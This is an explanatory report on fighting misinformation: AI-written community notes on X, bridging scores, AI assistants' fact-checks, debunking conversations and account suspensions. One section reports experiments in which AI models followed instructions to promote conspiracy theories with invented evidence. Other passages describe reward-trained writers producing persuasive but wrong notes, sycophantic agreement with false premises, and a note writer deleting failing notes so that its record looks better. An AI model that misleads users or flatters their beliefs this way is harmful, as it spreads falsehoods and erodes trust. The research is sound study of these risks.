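The Board had little data. Meta gave it only headline figures, in confidence, and most of the Board's evidence came from X. The Board did not rule on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers, because Meta hadn't asked, but it has elsewhere urged the company to keep both fact-checkers and community notes. Meta's *Community Notes* states that in its Latin American tests, the company will publish notes and move away from fact-checkers only once it is confident that the system works.

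### What needs a public post

A note is useful because many people see the same post. A few hundred raters can evaluate the note once, and everyone who sees the post later benefits. Meta therefore allows notes only on public content, not on private posts or messages. It also asks raters whether a note fits near-identical copies of a post, so that one note can cover them all.

An AI assistant's answers are private, so no group of people rates the same answer. A thumbs-down shows that one user was dissatisfied, but not whether people who usually disagree with each other would share the complaint. An AI company could show the same answer to a panel of raters and apply the bridging formula to their ratings. This would select answers that both camps accept, so on a divisive question the company might reject an accurate answer for the same reason that X leaves note A unpublished.

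Community notes put pressure on authors to delete noted posts, but this pressure doesn't carry over to AI assistants. A verified user deletes a noted post because their followers can see the note, while an assistant has no followers or reputation at stake in a single private conversation.

Correcting people after they have seen a false claim may be easier in a chat, however. Meta notifies some people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared, but not those who only scrolled past. An AI company that keeps conversation histories could identify everyone who received a particular wrong answer and tell them. An assistant can also write an explanation with a source, the part of a note that readers in the survey trusted, without a crowd of contributors. This is one reason people already ask assistants to check posts.

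## Community notes written by AI

X has tried to reduce the delays and gaps in community notes by letting AI write them. It accepted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, but people still rate every note.

### Who writes and who decides

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from inside X. Outside developers can connect an AI writer to Community Notes. The AI writer receives lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. It researches a post and submits a note with a source. Contributors rate the note, knowing that AI wrote it, and the bridging algorithm decides whether it appears, as it does for notes written by people.

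A new AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends mainly on its recent record:

hit rate = (displayed notes − rejected notes) / all notes counted.

The number of notes an AI writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes that raters approve minus the percentage they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters approved 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit only about five notes a day.

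### Training writers on ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed also using the ratings to train AI writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would first train a model to predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft. They would combine those predictions into an expected note intercept, the score that decides whether a note appears, and then train the AI writer to produce drafts with higher expected scores.

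Li and colleagues, who include X staff, warn that a model trained to please raters could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also worry that notes could become bland, that raters could face more notes than they can handle, and that volunteers could lose interest.

X now runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, which partly follows this idea. It drafts notes with an ordinary Grok model and with a version trained on what people found helpful in earlier notes. A third model predicts whether raters will approve a draft and discards weak ones. X's published results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the training improved the notes.

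### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the most careful comparison of AI and human notes, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| Raters | Average share of "helpful" ratings, AI notes | Average share of "helpful" ratings, human notes |
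|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI writer started later because X offered it a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes collected a median of 22.

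A note with few ratings needs better ones to appear. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the algorithm treats each note roughly as if it had started with nine ratings of zero:

note intercept ≈ r × k / (k + 9),

where k is the number of ratings and r is how far the average rating exceeds what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note with 51 ratings needs an r of 0.47, while a note with 22 needs 0.56.

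Li and Bakker dealt with this problem in three main ways. First, they analysed individual ratings instead of note scores. After allowing for differences between raters and between notes, they found that AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).

Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Third, they compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other. X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

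The late start therefore probably explains most of the AI notes' lower display rate. But the AI notes were only slightly better in quality. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71% of pairs and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest.

Ratings also can't establish whether a note is accurate. When raters found fault with a note, they were about as likely to call it incorrect if AI had written it (24.0%) as if a person had (22.6%). They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for notes written by people), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

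### The R Street figures

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, covers every AI note writer on X from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes and people wrote about 392,000.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings per displayed note | 304 | 908 |
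| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The first row compares notes on different posts, which may be why it seems to contradict Li and Bakker. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, while people can write about any post, including those few raters will see. Of the human notes Li and Bakker examined on posts their AI writer had chosen, X displayed 18.0%, the same rate as for AI notes in the R Street data. Much of the twofold gap may therefore come from the choice of posts.

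The two groups of writers also differ. AI writers have to pass X's checks and lose their quota if they do badly, while the human average includes beginners. 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do. If X displayed none of those notes, the display rate for the other human notes would be 10.8%.

The second row leaves out notes that never reached a verdict, which were the large majority in both groups. Those notes may be worse, or more divisive, than the ones that did. That possibility also weakens the R Street Institute's projection that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if people rated 7,040 neglected ones, because the projection assumes the neglected notes would succeed as often as the settled ones. The times to a verdict were similar for both groups, but they don't include any delay before a note is written.

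### X's own writer

By June 2026, the Community Writer was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it proposed first 60% of the time, so the late start that held back Li and Bakker's writer is now less of a problem. X's largest list now picks up half of its posts within about three hours of publication, and a tenth within nine minutes.

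To avoid wasting raters' time, the Community Writer also skips posts that are unlikely to get a displayed note. Once a note has at least three ratings, the system checks every minute whether to delete it. Deletion can also make the system's record look better, because many failing notes are deleted before raters can formally reject them, and X counts those notes as deleted instead.

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's figures support this and suggest that authorship is even more concentrated, because the Community Writer, which uses several accounts, alone wrote more than half of the notes displayed in June. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote only 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

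Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, so AI writers may not account for the whole increase. In November 2025, X also introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

### What a fixed supply of ratings can settle

Demand for notes went unmet before AI writers arrived. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, counted 5.9 million requests for notes between June 2024 and May 2025, but only 672,732 notes calling a post misleading. Many requests were for the same post, so the gap is smaller than these totals suggest. Requested posts also averaged more than twice as many views as the posts contributors wrote about. AI writers that follow requests can therefore write notes for posts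 that more people see.

Once drafting is cheap, ratings become the limit. At the costs in the R Street data, a million ratings would produce

1,000,000 / 304 ≈ 3,290 displayed AI notes, or

1,000,000 / 908 ≈ 1,100 displayed human notes.

If rejected notes are included, the same million ratings would settle about 3,710 AI notes or 1,610 human ones.

People gave about 33.6 million ratings during the seven months, and X displayed 40,791 notes. If all notes had needed as few ratings per displayed note as AI notes did, the same ratings would have produced about 110,600 displayed notes, 2.7 times as many. Writing more drafts would not raise that limit, and could lower it by leaving fewer ratings for each one.

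The real gain from switching to AI would probably be smaller. The figure of 908 overstates how many ratings a typical note needs, because it includes ratings of notes that never appeared and ratings that arrived after a note had qualified. Laprevotte found a median of 57 ratings on displayed notes. Ratings are also not interchangeable, because a note needs support from both camps and volunteers choose what to rate. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to appear.

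X could also make better use of the ratings it has. Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already published. His rule uses four measures for each camp: how strongly raters supported the note, how strongly they opposed it, how many people rated it, and how many of them were far from the centre. To appear, a note must do at least as well as five published notes on all eight measures, even after one more hostile rating. In addition, no rejected note can match or beat it on all eight.

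In a replay of 857,256 notes, adding this rule to X's own system would have displayed 39% more notes from the same ratings. People whom X had asked to rate notes at random found the additions somewhat less helpful than X's published notes overall (85.8% of ratings were favourable, compared with 90.8%). With the rule, one hostile account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

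AI-written notes have therefore eased the coverage problem without solving it. They probably use ratings more efficiently, but they don't add raters, and accurate notes still don't appear when the two camps disagree about them.

### A few writers and the sources they share

When one system writes half of the displayed notes, its mistakes can recur across thousands of posts. The Community Writer uses two models to draft notes and a third to predict whether raters will approve them. All three are versions of Grok, so they may all miss the same error. People don't always provide an independent check either, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to Grok. Raters can still reject a bad note, but they may not notice an error if they rely on the same sources as the writer.

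Many of those sources are journalists. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who more often linked to posts on X. The R Street Institute found that AI writers relied heavily on news agencies and fact-checking sites. AI writers can repeat what a reporter has established about a new event, but they can't replace the reporting. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* likewise saw AI note writers as a complement to their work rather than a substitute.

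It is less clear whether AI is driving volunteers away. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month had fallen by 8.4%, and that the community shrank in 2025, though it grew in Japan. AI writers arrived only in September 2025 and wrote few notes at first, so they can't explain most of the decline. The number of notes written by people then stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month until March 2026.

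In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer that people were satisfied with the AI note, but volunteers may never have seen those posts, or may have stopped competing with the AI. Another 30% had no AI note, so X would lose a lot of coverage if its human writers left. Losing raters would be worse, because no note can appear without them.

### Bridging scores for assistants' answers

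In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of score on AI models' answers, with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit and collected eight answers to each. Five were the normal answers of different AI models, two argued for one side, and one gave a short paragraph to each side.

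Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer and said whether they approved of it. The researchers first ruled out any answer if another had more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the rest, they chose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

The answer with a paragraph for each side won most often. Approval of it differed by less than 5% between the sides on average, and was less than 10% below people's approval of an answer that argued only for their own side. People who disagree about abortion can therefore often agree on what makes a good answer about it. Liberals approved of the models' normal answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's.

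This is good evidence for using such scores on questions of values, but Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual disputes, where the method could favor a vague answer over an accurate one. Suppose 90% of one side and 45% of the other approve of the accurate answer, while 65% and 64% approve of the vague one. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so the rule picks the vague one because the gap between the sides is smaller.

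The experiment also tested finished answers and did not train a model on the scores. The closest example of such training in use is X's note-writing version of Grok. It has a narrower task than an assistant, and raters can reject each note before the public sees it. An assistant trained on predicted approval would answer users directly, without that check.

X's formula would also need changes. It places every rater on a single line of disagreement. X chose this design partly to avoid fitting noise in the data, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). But an assistant answers questions about medicine, religion and foreign wars, where people divide in different ways. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for people's positions on each issue, but that requires a new panel for every dispute. A company could reasonably use bridging scores to choose between answers it has already checked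 for accuracy, but not to decide which answer is accurate.

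## Corrections given by AI assistants

An AI assistant can correct a false claim for one person, usually within minutes of being asked, and can address that person's own reasons for believing the claim. Nobody checks the correction before the person reads it, whereas a community note appears under a post, for everyone, once enough raters agree.

### Fact-checks on request

On X, people ask for a fact-check by tagging an assistant in a reply to a post, often with the words "is this true?" The answer appears in the thread, where researchers can collect it. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service with its own account on X, between February and September 2025. Requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants and mostly concerned politics, economics and current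 events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

Many of the posts people doubt may be true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers fact-check requests made to Grok in January and February 2026 about 29,294 posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and called 51.4% true. Perplexity's model gave the same verdict in about four in five of a sample of these cases, so Grok was probably not just guessing.

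Community Notes can't help someone who wrongly doubts a true post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X showed none of them.

Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Only 3.3% of the posts ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that, in a sample from spring 2025, the median request to verify a post came six hours after the post. Posts that receive notes get half of their early reposts within about six hours, so even an instant answer often comes after much of the sharing.

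### Agreement with fact-checkers

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues also compared the assistants' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time.

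The professionals disagree with each other in more than a third of cases, so a mismatch with them isn't always an assistant's error. The sample is also only 100 posts, which gives a simple percentage a margin of error of about ±10 points. Comparing the assistants and the fact-checkers on the same posts narrows that margin, and the researchers found the gap statistically significant.

A September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This gap is so small that it gives little reason to think Grok-3 agreed with fact-checkers less often than they agreed with one another.

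In the original comparison, versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account did. Their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. Some of the public account's errors may therefore come from how X deployed the model rather than from the model itself.

Grok's replies also gave readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

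### How verdicts change belief

An early experiment on belief had discouraging results. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw ones written by people, and some saw none.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true ones as true. It labeled four true headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. Its fact-checks did not significantly change people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks improved that ability by 18 percentage points.

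Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because an uncertain reply made them seem possible. The first result rests on only four headlines and the second on only two. ChatGPT was often unsure because it had no information about recent events, a problem that web search can reduce.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 705 people. The researchers built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one by restricting each to certain news outlets and instructing it to reflect that side's views. In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the other, 293 people chose one. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about each one.

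| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, people who used both | Change in trust, people who chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline. When they were wrong, trust in the headlines moved in the wrong direction. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same question again. But that would not explain why trust in the headlines rose and fell with the chatbots' verdicts.

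Because people follow the verdict, the benefit depends on how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot gives the right verdict with probability a on true and false headlines alike, and never answers "unverifiable". With the figures for people who used both chatbots, the gap in trust between true and false headlines grows by

(0.93 + 0.78)a − (0.96 + 0.45)(1 − a) = 1.71a − 1.41(1 − a).

The gap grows by 1.40 points at 90% accuracy and by 0.46 points at 60%, but shrinks when accuracy is below about 45%. The calculation is rough because the headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been harder for people to judge.

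The chatbots' politics made little difference. People trusted false headlines less after a correct verdict from either side's chatbot. A true headline that favoured the other party gained less trust when the person also saw the chatbot as politically distant, but only in the experiment where people used both chatbots.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Grok's public reputation may have influenced people more than the slant of an unfamiliar chatbot did.

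AI fact-checks may reach some people who distrust professional ones. In September 2025, Hegemann tested different kinds of fact-check on 1,450 Republicans in a simulated feed. According to LSE USAPP (2025), a London School of Economics blog on American politics, the posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Fact-checks from AI and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than those from independent organisations did.

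### Debunking dialogues

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people may have believed them for years and rejected many corrections. In a 2024 trial, people talked with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the procedure to find out why it works.

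Each participant described a theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. The model restated the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with the model for several turns and rated their confidence again. The model could respond to each participant's own reasons. If someone doubted the moon landing because the flag seemed to fly without wind, the model could explain that a rod along the top edge held it out.

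In an experiment with 903 people, average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among those who discussed the belief with an AI model. It fell 1.4 points among those who talked to the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% of those who discussed the belief ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something unrelated.

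Another experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one part of the procedure at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers announced that the AI would try to persuade people, presented the conversation as a debate, told the model only to inform, or halved the length of its replies. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences, so tone or length may still matter a little.

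A single message that addressed the person's reasons for their belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (margin of error 58% to 101%). An assistant may get most of the benefit from its first reply. A community note also supplies evidence, but its writer can't know each reader's reasons.

A personal reply seems to add something beyond a list of facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared debunking conversations with a static list of known facts. It tested 472 people 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025.

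In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief in the participant's theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat and about 6 points compared with the list. The list gave general facts about the event and did not rebut particular theories, so a note that rebutted the participant's theory might do better.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the model had less evidence to use than it would have against an old conspiracy theory. It relied more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

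Evidence of effects on later beliefs was mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had been through the first debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But after a mass shooting at a Michigan church, people from the Kirk experiment were no less likely than the comparison groups to believe conspiracy theories about it, though they scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

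In a 2025 replication, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI, so deference to AI probably doesn't explain the change. However, most of these trials come from one group of researchers and their collaborators, and all of them corrected people who had not asked for it.

Outside an experiment, even a persuasive correction from an AI assistant can't help people who believe a false claim unless they ask for it. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few.

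### Persuasion towards falsehood

Conversation with an AI model can debunk conspiracy theories, but it can also promote them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others. They allowed the model to invent evidence except where they required true arguments.

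| Model | Change in belief when arguing against | Change in belief when arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This is good evidence that safeguards can work, but the ordinary safeguards on the other models did little to stop them. Because these models were following instructions to mislead, the experiment shows what a company, or someone building on its model, could make an assistant do. It doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people unprompted.

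When GPT-4o promoted a false theory, telling it to use only true arguments reduced the share of its checkable claims that were false from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction also cut the model's effect on people's beliefs by more than half. When the model debunked a theory, the same instruction barely reduced its effect.

Accurate claims could still mislead, because the model selected suggestive facts and left out the context. The Chicago Tribune headline about a doctor's death after vaccination misled in much the same way. Checking each sentence of an answer would miss this problem, since every sentence could be true.

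After the conversations that promoted a theory, another AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants received the correction immediately, but a user misled in private usually would not.

Promoting a theory had much less effect on what people said they would post. In the experiment with four newer models, debunking reduced the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. When the models promoted a theory, the largest increase for any model was 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. Participants only wrote mock posts, so the results concern intentions. They suggest that someone may believe a claim but hesitate to pass it on.

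### Breaking news and images

Assistants have less evidence to retrieve when a claim is new. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims its staff were checking, just before it published each article. Its reporters wrote neutral questions that an ordinary reader might ask. In five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors.

Many of the false answers involved images or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Grok misidentified a fire near Glasgow's Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but dated the footage to 2024 and named a street. Such details could make the false answer more convincing.

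Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used its programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the model received links to posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its consumer product consistently debunked the same claims.

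These are fair objections to treating the results as a measure of what most users see. But Google repeated the questions after Full Fact contacted it, when articles debunking many of the claims were already online, so its test provides little evidence of the answers people would have received on the first day. For Grok, using the programming interface may have made the results look better, since Renault and colleagues found that answers from the interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than answers from the public account did.

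NPR's test of foreign propaganda had more encouraging results than Full Fact's test, and timing may also explain part of the difference. Some of the stories NPR used were months old, while Full Fact tested claims before it had published its own checks. Many of Full Fact's claims also depended on identifying a picture.

Fact-checkers can quickly supply evidence that AI assistants lack. During the 2026 war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition, Grok often cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that mentions rose from three on the day before the war to 214 on its second day. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

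After a missile hit a school in Minab, Factnameh traced videos to the site, while other posts claimed the videos came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok then used Factnameh's findings in hundreds of replies. One human investigation can therefore support many individual corrections, though we can't tell from that count how many of the replies were right.

That route depends on AI companies having access to fact-checkers' pages. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

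### Leading questions

A user who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has already assumed that it did, whereas asking whether it did would invite a check. An assistant that tries to help by supplying a reason confirms the false claim without assessing it.

AI companies use people's ratings to teach models which answers users prefer, and people often prefer agreement. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it supported a theory they already found plausible. Training on such ratings could reward a model for agreeing with false claims.

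The Indian fact-checking site Alt News observed that Grok almost always copied a user's tone and language. When an assistant does this, readers may think it supports a claim that it is actually rejecting.

A reader can get a more favourable correction from an AI assistant by asking a different question. This doesn't work with a community note, because its writer responds to the post and every reader sees the same text.

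The tests that used false premises about quantum computing and loaded questions about Ukraine show that a question's wording can encourage mistakes, but not how often this happens in ordinary fact-checks. Wack and Warren selected requests containing phrases such as "is this true". Full Fact deliberately used neutral wording, so its questions did not encourage the mistakes it found.

### What other readers miss

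Even on X, where anyone can read them, most of Grok's corrections reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. Suppose a false post gets 100,000 views and 20 people ask Grok about it. At 44 views per reply, the corrections would get at most 880 views in total. A Community Note that appeared after 80% of the post's views would still appear under the post for the remaining 20,000 views.

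An assistant's explanation can therefore suit the person who asked better than a public note would, but help other people less. It may also make a public correction less likely if people ask Grok instead of requesting or writing a note. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used note activity from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project activity for the next three months. The numbers of requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

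Other changes on X could explain some of that decline. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a helpful note. That comparison can't rule out a general loss of volunteers, since people who leave Community Notes stop helping with every post, including those nobody asks Grok about.

Unlike notes, individual corrections also don't require agreement between people with different viewpoints. Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats Perplexity, and the two assistants often rate the same post differently. In the experiment where people chose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both chatbots were usually right, but when one assistant is wrong, its users don't see the same correction as people who chose another.

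## Suspending accounts

Account suspension temporarily or permanently removes the person who posted a false claim from the service. A correction still lets them post another, and downranking only shrinks their audience.

### Why a few accounts matter

Suspending accounts can reduce misinformation only if a limited number of accounts spread much of it. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that a small group of main producers and repeat spreaders played a key role in spreading low-credibility vaccine content. When a platform suspends such an account, the account's followers stop seeing its posts, and people who used to repost them have to find another source. The owner may open a new account, but it starts with no followers.

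In the reshare model, suspending an account removes the first views of all its later posts and the shares that would have followed. The benefit depends on how easily other accounts can replace those posts. Suspension prevents 10,000 views of a post that would have had 1,000 first views and an R of 0.9. But if other accounts post the same claim and bring it 400 first views, the claim still gets 4,000 views.

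The effect of suspending accounts is hard to predict, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain in describing their simulation of account removals. Some repeat offenders in their data on the 2020 election had millions of followers, but smaller accounts might have shared the same stories enough to keep them spreading. Timing also matters, because a large account that regularly shares rumours in the first five minutes has far more influence than a small one that occasionally shares them hours later.

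### Twitter after the Capitol riot

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and began removing about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 active users (*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, 2024).

Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* gives figures for 599,686 panel members who had posted at least one link during the election period. The 1,361 members Twitter suspended (0.23%) had shared 24.13% of the panel's misinformation. On average, a suspended member had shared about 140 times as much misinformation as a member who kept their account. If nobody else had changed their behaviour, removing the suspended members would have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter.

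About 26% of the remaining members had followed at least one suspended account, and they shared less misinformation after the suspensions, probably in part because they could no longer retweet those accounts. Many people who had spread misinformation but were not suspended also left Twitter, including followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

McCabe and colleagues conclude that the suspensions reduced misinformation but cannot tell by how much, because the riot happened at almost the same time. The violence may have made some people less willing to share claims of a stolen election. Comparing followers of suspended accounts with other users doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups may have reacted differently to the riot.

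An ordinary loss of interest after the election is a less likely explanation for the drop in misinformation sharing after 6 January 2021. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that sharing fell immediately after the 2016 election but stayed relatively high after the 2020 election until 6 January.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tried to control for news events by comparing Twitter users with similar Reddit users, who lived through the same events. They followed 1,778 Twitter accounts and estimated each user's political leaning from the news sites they linked to. Just after the suspensions, the Twitter users' links became more extreme, by roughly the distance between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost.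 Over the following year, their links moved back towards the centre. The Reddit users showed neither change.

The comparison makes it more likely that something specific to Twitter caused both changes. But only 1,335 of the 1,778 accounts were still active in April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to have become inactive, which may explain part of the later drift. The study measured political leaning, which is weak evidence of whether people shared fewer falsehoods.

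### Where the audience goes

Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that suspended users consistently move to services such as Telegram and Gab, and that more misinformation there might offset the fall on Twitter.

Suppose a tenth of an account's followers move with it to a fringe platform, where it posts twice as often. In total, its followers see 80% fewer of its posts, but those who moved see twice as many. That is a good result if harm comes from many people seeing a few false claims, and a bad one if it comes from a few people seeing a great many.

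Research is mixed on whether users who lose one platform move to others. Buntain and Snegovaya cite work by Ribeiro and colleagues on Parler, a lightly moderated network that went offline after the riot, as evidence that users move to other extreme platforms. Parler's users had already found one fringe network, so switching to another was probably easy for them. A user suspended from Twitter loses access to a mainstream audience, which a fringe network can't replace.

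Material from banned accounts can also return to mainstream platforms through fringe sites. Buntain and Snegovaya describe another study in which extreme video makers whom YouTube had removed kept a catalogue of their work on BitChute, a more permissive site, and ordinary Twitter users then shared those videos.

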